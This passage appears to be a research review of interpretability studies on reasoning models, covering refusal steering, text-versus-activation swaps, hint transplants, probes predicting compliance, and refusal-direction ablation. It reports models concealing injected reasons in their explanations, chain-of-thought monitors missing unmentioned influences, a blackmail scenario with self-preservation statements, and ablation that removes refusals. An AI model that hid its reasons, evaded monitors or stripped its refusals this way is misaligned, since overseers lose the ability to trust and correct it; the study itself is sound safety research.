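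Neither of the simple hypotheses fits these results. With the original text in place, steering overturned too many refusals for the text alone to determine the answer, but too few for an early direction alone to determine it. Steering changed 39 answers while the reasoning stayed fixed, so Yang and colleagues' suggestion that it works by biasing the reasoning is also too strong. Their broader conclusion, that refusal depends on both the activations and the text, fits better. The feedback hypothesis predicts that the unsteered model's activations shift towards compliance as it reads the new text, but they did not measure this.

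### The missing baselines

The 0% in the table is a result of how the requests were chosen. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this same model often refuses a prompt after one chain of thought and complies after another, so it might have complied with some of the 100 requests if it had written a second chain without steering. If it would have complied with 10 of them, the steered text would account for 38 points, not 48. Fresh unsteered chains for the same requests would show how often this happens, but Yang and colleagues generated one chain per condition, always taking the most probable token.

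They also steered the model with no reasoning text, and it complied 70% of the time, compared with 39% when the original text was in place. They conclude that the original text counteracts the steering. That conclusion requires knowing how often the unsteered model complies without reasoning text, which they did not measure. If that rate were 30%, steering would add 40 points without the text and 39 with it, so the text would barely weaken the effect of steering.

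Another experiment on the same model makes a rate that high unlikely. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) forced the model to begin its answer after an empty reasoning section. Compared with normal reasoning, this raised the share of safe responses from 46.6% to 99.7% on 310 policy-violating requests, and from 48.8% to 96.8% on 250 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Only eight jailbreak responses were unsafe without reasoning. Even if all eight came from the 122 jailbreak prompts that the model had handled safely with reasoning, the rate for those prompts would be under 7%. The prompts and the safety classifier differ from those of Yang and colleagues, but the missing figure is probably close to zero. If so, steering gains about 70 points without the original text and 39 when the text opposes it, which supports Yang and colleagues'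 view that the text counteracts steering.

The same results limit how far that view generalises. On the prompts Jiang and colleagues used, reasoning made unsafe responses much more common. This is partly because their classifier rated the reasoning together with the answer, so a refusal that followed harmful reasoning could still count as unsafe. Even so, there is no sign that reasoning protects this model in general. A chain that reaches a refusal makes the refusal harder to overturn, and Yang and colleagues studied only requests that produced such chains.

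### Mismatched text

Two of the four combinations pair the model with text it would probably not have written in that state. The unsteered model reads compliant reasoning, and the steered model reads reasoning that leads to refusal. Models often drop ideas from such off-policy text and return to what they would otherwise have done. In the first case, that would bring back some refusals, so the 48% figure would understate the text's influence. In the second, it would help the steered model ignore the refusing text, so the 39% figure would overstate the influence of steering and again understate that of the text.

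The size of this bias is unknown. One could estimate it by sampling many chains from the unsteered model, keeping the rare ones that lean towards compliance, and comparing their effect with the steered text's.

These results all come from a single distilled model. The share carried in the text could easily differ in a model such as gpt-oss-20b, where the outcome became settled more gradually.

### Reasoning written under an unmentioned hint

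Macar and colleagues made a similar swap without editing the activations. The original cause was a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without one. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each of these, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

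They then cut each chain after its first sentence, placed that sentence in a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. If $q$ is the question without the hint and $S_1,\dots,S_i$ are the transplanted sentences, the experiment estimates

$$p_i=P(\text{hinted answer}\mid q,S_1,\dots,S_i)$$

for every $i$. If the hint had produced obviously bad reasoning, the model without the hint would have corrected it and $p_i$ would have stayed low. If one sentence had done most of the work, $p_i$ would have jumped at that point. Instead it usually rose gradually over the whole chain. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", with which these models often begin a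 correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

The hint's influence clearly persists in the text after the hint is removed. The gradual rise is weaker evidence about how the hint works, because all 40 chains ended in the hinted answer. Any chain that leads to an answer will make that answer more likely as it goes on, with or without a hint. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a fair comparison. One advantage over the refusal experiment is that the transplanted text is probably closer to on-policy. The model sees the same question in both prompts, and it might have written most of the hinted text anyway.

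The transplant shows what the text does without the hint, but the crossed design also requires testing the hint without the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, studied both the hint's direct effect on the answer and its effect through the reasoning text, mostly in chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it. They kept the hint in the prompt and replaced this reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. Where it did not change, the hint was enough to produce the answer without the reasoning. They also used causal mediation analysis to separate the two effects, and found that some of the effect of unmentioned hints passed through the text.

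Whether a chain mentions a hint can also depend on chance. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once in 16 attempts that ended in the hinted answer. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. A monitor that reads several samples may therefore catch some, but not all, of the influences that a single chain omits.

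### Inserting a reason the model never had

In both transplants, a real influence on the model produced the text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote the text themselves, a method they call Thought Injection. They asked a model for lists with a predictable member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always includes Einstein. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a decision to leave that member out. An "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" version gave a milder one, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. The model then continued reasoning and wrote its list. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing, and a judge model checked whether the answer gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

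The experiment used 50 lists and three reasoning models, with 100 samples per list for each condition, or 45,000 in all.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appears, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item appears, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item appears, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model discloses extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
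| Model discloses plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The size of these effects is surprising because handwritten text had little effect on blackmail in the experiments of Macar and colleagues. The position of the text may explain part of the difference. Hao and colleagues inserted it at the beginning, before the model had any plan to return to, and nothing important depended on who was on the list. The text was also a direct command to omit something. The two Qwen models obeyed it about equally often whichever reason came with it, which suggests that the omissions were mostly due to the command and owed very little to the professed hatred of humans. Declarations of self-preservation likewise had hardly any effect in the blackmail experiments, although plans did. The experiment by Hao and colleagues shows that text can direct an action without any prior internal cause, but it doesn't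 show that a sentence can give a model a new value.

On average, the three models did not disclose the extreme reasons 92% of the time. Instead, they offered respectable explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. This cannot be only because the models were unable to report the inserted text, since Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reasons four times as often as the extreme ones. Training against hateful statements could explain the difference.

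The exact rate is less certain. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when a model had omitted the item, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 runs with inserted text. If they asked it after every run, some models, most often DeepSeek-R1, were explaining an omission they had not made, and those answers would count as non-disclosure. The judge also did not count partial admissions as disclosure.

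For Qwen3-8B, Hao and colleagues also compared the activations during these explanations with persona vectors. The highest alignment over the 50 lists was 0.56 for the sycophancy vector and 0.41 for the dishonesty vector. The paper gives no corresponding figures for honest explanations, so these values are weak evidence that the models were being deceptive. The behavioural result is more useful to someone looking for bad reasons, because the inserted reason appeared in the reasoning text but was usually absent from the model's explanation.

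### Moving activations instead of words

The reverse swap takes activations from a run with written reasoning and puts them into a run without it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* with two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on school-level arithmetic problems. They had the model reason step by step and saved its residual stream at each token of the reasoning, for about half of the layers. They then gave it the same problem and told it to state only the final number. At the last position of this prompt, they replaced the residual stream at one layer with a saved vector from the same layer and let the model continue.

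Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the original reasoning had gone wrong, at least one swap produced the right answer. Each problem allowed a very large number of swaps, which makes this figure less impressive. In a later check on 100 problems, about 65,000 swaps had succeeded, or roughly 650 per problem. A single swap succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer. The content of the vector also mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors from successful swaps with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% still gave the right answer.

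Some swaps caused the model to disregard the instruction and write out its reasoning in full, and 62.5% of those runs reached the right answer. When it gave only a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more often than without a swap. Vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than those from the last quarter, at 33.6% against 22.0%. If the activations built up a finished answer that the swap could transfer, the late vectors should have done best. It seems more likely that a successful swap restarts the written reasoning, perhaps with some useful information about the problem, and the model then calculates the answer in the text. The comparison between full-reasoning and number-only runs is not controlled, because the vectors that set off full reasoning may differ in other ways from those that did not.

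*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary language models. Swapping activations from runs with reasoning into runs without it made the second group behave more like the first, while random activations did not. Activations from a different question had a weaker but still noticeable effect, so part of what the swap transfers is not specific to the question.

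Most of what makes the answer correct does seem to be specific. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 reasoning tasks. For each question they averaged the vectors whose swap had led to the right answer, $c^+$, and those whose swap had not, $c^-$. They then turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along

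$$d\propto c^+-0.5\,c^-$$

while keeping its length the same. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved with written reasoning, and it wrote about a tenth as many tokens. Building $d$ requires knowing the right answer in advance, however, because the answer determines which vectors go into which average. On a yes-or-no question, such a direction might do little more than point towards "yes". When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy went back to 46%.

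The refusal direction is an average over many requests, and it still changed the model's answers to new ones. A disposition has to apply across requests like this, whereas the solution to an arithmetic problem applies only to that problem. These experiments show that activations can carry information from written reasoning into a run without that reasoning, but none tested whether a value or a goal can be moved in the same way.

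## Probing activations during the reasoning

Swapping text or activations between runs shows what each can cause, but it puts the model into states it would rarely reach by itself. A probe doesn't alter the run. It uses the activations that a model computes while reasoning to predict what the model will do at the end. Every run starts from the same activations, but the runs diverge within a few sentences of reasoning, and a probe might detect which way each one is going. If it predicts the outcome better than someone who reads the text, the activations may contain a decision that the text leaves out, depending on what the probe has learned to recognise.

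### Building a probe for a later outcome

Most of the experiments follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Have the model write chains of thought for a set of prompts, and split them into sentences.
2. Label each sentence with the later outcome. To get the label, cut the chain after that sentence, let the model finish from there, and record what it does.
3. Save the activation $a_i$ at the last token of each sentence $i$, at a chosen layer.
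4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
5. Test the classifier on prompts that it did not see during fitting.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which computes

$$\hat p_i=\sigma(w^\top a_i+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ form a direction in activation space, as a difference in means does, but the fitting procedure chooses them to separate the labels as well as possible.

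Testing a classifier on new prompts is essential because neighbouring sentences in a chain of thought share nearly all of their context and usually their label. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier could score well just by recognising the topic.

Studies can define their probe labels differently. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, made the model answer immediately after each sentence, so their labels show what it would do if it stopped reasoning there. Kortukov and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, usually ten times, and used the share of completions that showed the behaviour as the label. Resampling captures what a sentence contributes through later steps, which forced answers miss. The two kinds of label become more similar towards the end of the chain.

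### Comparing a probe with readers of the text

Chan and colleagues were the first to directly compare probes with text readers at predicting whether a reasoning model will comply with a harmful request. Their main model, s1.1-7B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics examples, with no further safety training. In one case, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway. The researchers took activations from the last layer, compressed each to 50 numbers and fitted the probe to those.

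The text classifiers included GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to predict the outcome. Another group of classifiers judged whether the reasoning itself was harmful, on the assumption that harmful reasoning leads to a harmful answer. The researchers also trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, on the same labels as the probe.

Only about a quarter of the responses were safe, so always predicting "unsafe" would be right about three-quarters of the time. Chan and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for safe responses, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses predicted to be safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that were predicted to be safe). On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, the probe scored 69.1 out of 100, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1, and random guessing would score 27.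 On two other benchmarks, the probe scored 19 and 9 points higher than the best text reader.

The margins on StrongReject varied between models:

| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text reader | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
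| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

F1 depends on the classifier's cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe". PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every possible cut-off. The probe had a clearly better PR-AUC for only two of the five models, and the best text classifier beat it by 7 points on the distilled Llama.

Chan and colleagues also asked seven computer science graduate students to predict the outcome for 60 chains. Students given 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.52, and those without them averaged 0.57. A probe trained on the same 100 examples did better than both groups. In interviews, the students said they had looked for cues such as the length of the chain or the word "illegal", which did not help. The sample is very small. If a quarter of the 60 responses were safe, each student's F1 depended on about 15 items, and the difference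 between the two groups means little.

The StrongReject data for s1.1-7B contain only one chain of thought per prompt (10,263 examples, at about 33 sentences per chain), so a probe could do quite well by learning which requests the model tends to answer, regardless of its reasoning. Without any of the reasoning, the probe already had an F1 of about 50. This rose steadily to between 75 and 80 as the probe received activations from later in the chain, so the reasoning did add something. But with one chain per prompt, the experiment cannot show whether the probe would distinguish a chain that leads to refusal from one that leads to compliance on the same prompt.

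Kortukov and colleagues collected several chains per prompt. They also used their probes to choose between candidate sentences during generation. This changed how the models behaved, so the probes must distinguish to some extent between continuations of the same prompt.

### Behaviour already written, words about to come, or a decision

If a probe at the twentieth sentence correctly predicts a refusal, there are three possible explanations. The model may already have written that it should decline, in which case the probe is detecting behaviour in the text. It may be about to write "I can't help with this", in which case the activation has to contain whatever is needed to produce those words. Or it may be set to refuse but neither have written so nor be about to. Only in the third case would the activations hold a decision ahead of the text.

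Kortukov and colleagues tried to separate detecting past behaviour from predicting future behaviour. They studied four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviours: refusal, sycophancy, obeying instructions injected into a document, and choosing multiple-choice options that favour survival, wealth or immediate reward. For each behaviour, they trained a probe on 100 prompts and tested it on another 100. Across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probes correctly predicted the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, with accuracy above 70% in 20 of them.

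These accuracies depend on how common each behaviour is. Because gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its responses, that choice could be more likely than not on at most about 15% of prompts, and always guessing "no" would be right on at least about 85%. The predicted probabilities are better evidence, since in every combination they were closer to the measured ones than a constant guess at the average. They were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on refusal, sycophancy and injected instructions, and by 20 to 30 points on the multiple-choice questions. Some of that error comes from the labels, because an estimate from ten completions is off by about 12 points on average when the true probability is 50%. Even a perfect probe would therefore seem to make errors.

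Kortukov and colleagues then trained a second set of probes only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour is already present. When applied to the reasoning, these probes were much worse than the first set at predicting what the model would do. The difference shrank in the last third of the chain and disappeared in the answer. They conclude that models have separate representations for behaviour that has occurred and behaviour that is likely to occur, which they call detection features and prediction features.

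A simpler possible explanation is that final answers differ from reasoning in tone, format and position, so a probe trained only on answers encounters unfamiliar activations when applied to reasoning. It might fail for that reason even if the model used a single representation for both. Researchers could check this by training the detection probe on reasoning sentences that already state the behaviour. Whatever the cause, the failure matters for tools built from finished answers, such as persona vectors, because a direction that detects sycophancy in a completed reply may be a poor predictor of it two thousand tokens earlier.

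A different test is needed to distinguish a decision from words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same position, one to predict the final answer and the other to predict the candidate the model would name next. Their main task was an artificial puzzle with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, wrote out its working as part of its response and nearly always reached the right answer. Han and colleagues took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one, so the two probes had different targets.

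The probe for the next-named candidate was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Han and colleagues summarise the difference as

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}}=\big(\mathrm{Acc}_M-\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big)-\big(\mathrm{Acc}_F-\tfrac{1}{K}\big)$$

where $M$ is the next mention, $F$ is the final answer and $K$ is the number of candidates, with the guessing rates averaged over puzzles. Guessing the next mention is slightly easier because the right answer is excluded. The gap was about 0.70 here and 0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B.

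Using only a probe for the final answer would have been misleading. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Someone who measured only one token before might have concluded that the model had already chosen its answer.

The probe may also have failed to find the final answer because it was too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe found it 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength. Any natural signal in the same direction must therefore have been very faint. The model could still have encoded its answer along another direction that the probe did not learn.

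In another experiment, they replaced the activation before a mention of one candidate with the activation from before a mention of another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed. The test was exploratory, and the activation before a word necessarily influences that word. Still, it illustrates how a model can mention an option, and a probe can detect the mention in advance, without the option having much effect on the final answer.

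Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark with its reasoning mode on, and used a probe that combined activations from the whole chain so far. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option mentioned, with accuracy 63 points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above it for the next mention. It could predict the final answer even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not simply detecting the correct option.

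The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles. They point out that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent. One possible explanation is that the model had not yet worked out the answer by the end of the puzzle prompt, so there was no answer for a probe to find. The probe did no better than guessing at that point, and Llama answered the puzzles at chance level when it had to answer without reasoning first. With a knowledge question, the model may recall the answer as soon as it reads the question.

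### How early the outcome becomes readable

Esakkiraja and colleagues report the strongest evidence that a model can decide before it reasons. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks in which a model must choose whether to call an external tool. A linear probe at the last position before the reasoning predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions agreed with those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

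But the right choice on these benchmarks depends heavily on the prompt. One benchmark mixes straightforward requests with requests that none of the available tools can handle. In the other, the list of tools may be empty. A classifier given only the request and the tool list might predict much of what the model does, so the probe should be compared with that classifier. A probe AUC of 0.95 is much weaker evidence that the activations add information if the classifier reaches 0.93 than if it reaches 0.60.

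The probe's performance also dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later. This could mean that the model reconsiders the question. The drop could also come from the probe's position, since the end of the prompt is a fixed point where the model has just processed the whole request, while the 5% mark could fall on any token.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on single tokens from anywhere in the chain to predict answers to multiple-choice questions. These probes did little better than guessing. Attention probes, which learn how to weight and combine the tokens in the chain so far, worked well. The information was spread over a few positions that a single-token probe would usually miss.

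Boppana and colleagues compared these probes with two other ways to find out a model's answer partway through its reasoning. One was to interrupt the model and make it answer. The other was to have a chain-of-thought monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and state which answer the model had settled on, if any. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on fairly easy MMLU questions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

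On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. In 215 of 522 chains, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when a model continues to deliberate in writing although its answer is already predictable.

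Even on MMLU, some of the deliberation seems to reflect real uncertainty. The model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about half as often per step in chains where the probe was confident throughout as in other chains. These moments did not consistently come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

Cox and colleagues, whose early probes worked well on chat models, repeated the test on the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The probes' AUC before reasoning was considerably lower on three of the four tasks and stayed above 0.9 only for spotting anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. This agrees with the earlier finding that gpt-oss-20b settles on refusal gradually.

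Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer becomes stable. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer at once. With $p_i$ as the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in a chain was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so a single sentence often accounted for most of the change. On mathematics, logic and science problems, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b and after 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. An attention probe trained on one set of mathematics problems could also approximately locate the boundary in other kinds of problems.

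Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by altering numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the correct working from before the boundary, while in the first it had no later text to correct the errors. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text does have some influence and is better described as redundant when it agrees with the earlier working.

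Even when the boundary is early, the text before it still helped to produce the answer, because Scalena and colleagues kept only chains where the model had answered wrongly without reasoning. This selection excludes the cases that Boppana and colleagues call performative from the start, so the boundary can't be used to estimate how common those cases are.

### Answers, actions and values

Most of this evidence for early decisions is about answers to questions. Only two of the papers predict behaviour that plainly involves a model's values.

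| Work | What the probes predict | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | The option chosen on knowledge and science questions | Answer |
| Scalena and colleagues | Whether the model has reached its final answer | Answer |
| Han and colleagues | The final answer and the next candidate named | Answer |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers, including whether an action is socially acceptable | Answer, with one task on moral judgement |
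| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Whether the model calls a tool | Action that involves no particular value |
| Chan and colleagues | Whether the model complies with a harmful request | Behaviour related to values |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Refusal, sycophancy, obeying injected instructions, and choices about survival, wealth and reward | Behaviour related to values |

In Cox and colleagues' moral task, probes predicted the chat models' judgements of whether an action was appropriate with AUCs above 0.99. But the questions were about other people's actions, such as keeping things clean, so the answers show what a model recognises as acceptable and not how it would behave, though the two are easy to confuse. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", from which the answer follows, rather than the answer itself. A probe for refusal could likewise be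 detecting that the request is harmful, which models seem to represent separately from refusing.

Kortukov and colleagues' questions about survival and wealth come closer to values, but answering a questionnaire is different from pursuing a goal. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on what the models did. A disposition should also appear in more than one kind of situation, but Kortukov and colleagues trained and tested each probe on prompts from the same dataset. A stronger test would train a probe on the survival questions and apply it to a model working as an agent that is about to be replaced. None of these experiments involved a model that had learned to conceal a goal.

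Values may also behave differently from answers. A factual answer can be available as soon as the model has read the question, but whether a model flatters someone or helps with a harmful request often depends on how it comes to describe the situation. Kortukov and colleagues found many prompts on which the same model behaved differently from one run to the next. The easy MMLU questions are therefore a poor guide to how early a model decides on a borderline request.

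### Why a better probe does not mean missing text

Chan and colleagues attribute the weak results of the text readers to reasoning that does not reflect what the model will do, and they describe activations as the more reliable signal. But the model computes its activations from the text. If $x_i$ is the prompt together with the reasoning up to sentence $i$, then $a_i=f_\theta(x_i)$ for fixed weights $\theta$, and for any later outcome $y$

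$$I(a_i;y)\le I(x_i;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A computation cannot add information about the outcome that its input lacked. This holds as long as the text is complete and nobody has altered the activations. A good enough reader could then predict the outcome from the text at least as well as any probe.

To predict from the text whether the model will comply, a reader would need to know how this particular model reacts to particular words. In the experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the distilled Llama model mostly complied after one opening sentence and almost always refused after another that meant nearly the same. A probe trained on that model's activations can learn the association between wording and compliance, and so could a text classifier with enough examples. When a probe beats a text reader,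 it may only mean that the reader has not learned how the model responds to particular wording.

In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, for example, the monitor did worse than the probe on easy questions partly because its instructions were to identify an answer that the model had settled on, not to work out the answer itself. The text included the question from the start. When the researchers interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and made it answer from the same text, including its own reasoning up to that point, its accuracy was also high from the beginning.

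An experimenter can test whether a probe picks up something specific to the model that wrote the text by having a different model read the same text. The second model receives the same prompt and chain of thought but writes nothing. The experimenter saves its activations at the same sentence ends, trains a probe on them with the original labels and training prompts, and compares the two probes on the same test prompts. The second model should be about as capable as the one that wrote the text and come from a different model family, because models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their weights.

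The second model might simply be better or worse at understanding text. Using two models, each of which reads its own chains and the other's, corrects for this. If $R(m,n)$ is the score of a probe on model $m$'s activations while it reads text by model $n$, the average advantage of reading one's own text is

$$\tfrac12\big[R(A,A)-R(B,A)+R(B,B)-R(A,B)\big]$$

If one reader is better overall, its advantage cancels out, because each model appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Chan and colleagues already have suitable pairs, such as the Qwen-based s1.1-7B and the distilled Llama.

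ModernBERT is a partial version of this control, since it is a different model trained on the same labels. It scored 25 points below the probe on StrongReject but only 9 points below on HarmBench. It is much smaller than the models that wrote the text, and its results varied considerably between training runs, so its failures may reflect a limited ability to follow long reasoning.

If a comparable model's activations predicted the outcome equally well, a trained text monitor should be able to match the probe. The probe might still be more practical, because it needs little extra computation and worked for Chan and colleagues with as few as 50 training examples. If the activations of the model that wrote the reasoning gave better predictions, the difference would come from how that particular model responds to the text. This could equally be an early decision or the model's choice of its next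 few words, so the experiment would also need a second target of the kind that Han and colleagues used.

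## Steering a model that reasons before it answers

Steering can show that a model would behave differently with different activations, which a probe that predicts refusal cannot show. Developers could also use steering to correct an unwanted disposition. To steer a chat model, the experimenter chooses a direction, a layer and a strength. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, so the experimenter must also choose which tokens to take the direction from, which tokens to steer, and whether the model writes new reasoning while the steering is on. Published experiments differ on all of these choices, which explains why some of their results seem to conflict.

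### Which tokens to take the direction from

Experimenters have taken directions from the end of the prompt, from the reasoning and from the final answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refusal directions from the end of the prompt and from the reasoning in their four models. They computed each direction as a difference in mean activations. For the end-of-prompt direction, they compared prompts that the model nearly always refused with prompts that it nearly always answered. For the reasoning direction, they averaged over every token of the chain of thought and compared chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance.

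They then removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, an operation called ablation:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Ablation has no strength parameter because it removes the activation's entire component along $\hat r$.

The main test used 24 held-out prompts that all four models refuse. A score of 0 means refusal or an unfinished run, and 1 means full compliance.

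| Model | Score, reasoning direction | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Unfinished, reasoning direction | Unfinished, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 0.56 | 4.1% | 39.9% |

Only the distilled Llama shows a large difference in score. The other differences are about 0.1 or less and could be noise, given 24 prompts and widely spread scores. The distilled Llama often settles on refusal in the first sentence of its reasoning, which might explain why the end-of-prompt direction, taken before that sentence, works badly on it. But the end-of-prompt direction worked well on the distilled Qwen model, which reacts to opening sentences in much the same way.

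In gpt-oss-20b, the two directions had similar average scores but different outcomes. The end-of-prompt direction left 39.9% of runs unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or reduced to gibberish. Unfinished runs count as 0, so the finished runs must have averaged about 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the reasoning direction. The end-of-prompt direction therefore either left a run unfinished or removed the refusal almost completely. Steering results would be clearer if unfinished runs were counted separately.

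The two refusal directions also had low cosine similarity. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. Another possible reason is that the reasoning direction partly represents the text it came from, since chains that end in refusal often discuss declining.

Kortukov and colleagues took directions from the final answer and added them at every generated token. In gpt-oss-20b, this broke nearly every output for three of six behaviours, including refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a direction from the reasoning to remove refusals from the same model, with few broken runs. The two experiments differ in the source of the direction, in whether it was added or removed, and in strength, so it is unclear what caused the failure. Probes trained on answer tokens also predict later behaviour poorly during the reasoning, which is a separate reason to be wary of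 those tokens. For a new model, the safest course is to extract one direction from the prompt and another from the reasoning, then compare them on held-out prompts.

### What ablation costs

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. The 24 prompts make ablation look weaker than it is, because they are the ones that every model refused. Across all 487 held-out prompts, ablating the reasoning direction reduced the share with an average score below 0.4 from 93.4% to 3.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B. These results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used some of the held-out prompts to choose the layer. The comparison with chat models relies on earlier work with other prompts, and testing a chat model on the same prompts would make the evidence much stronger.

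The loss of capability is a clearer difference from chat models, where removing the refusal direction had hardly affected general ability. The researchers removed the reasoning direction from the four models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning tasks. Performance fell in ten of the twelve tests, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

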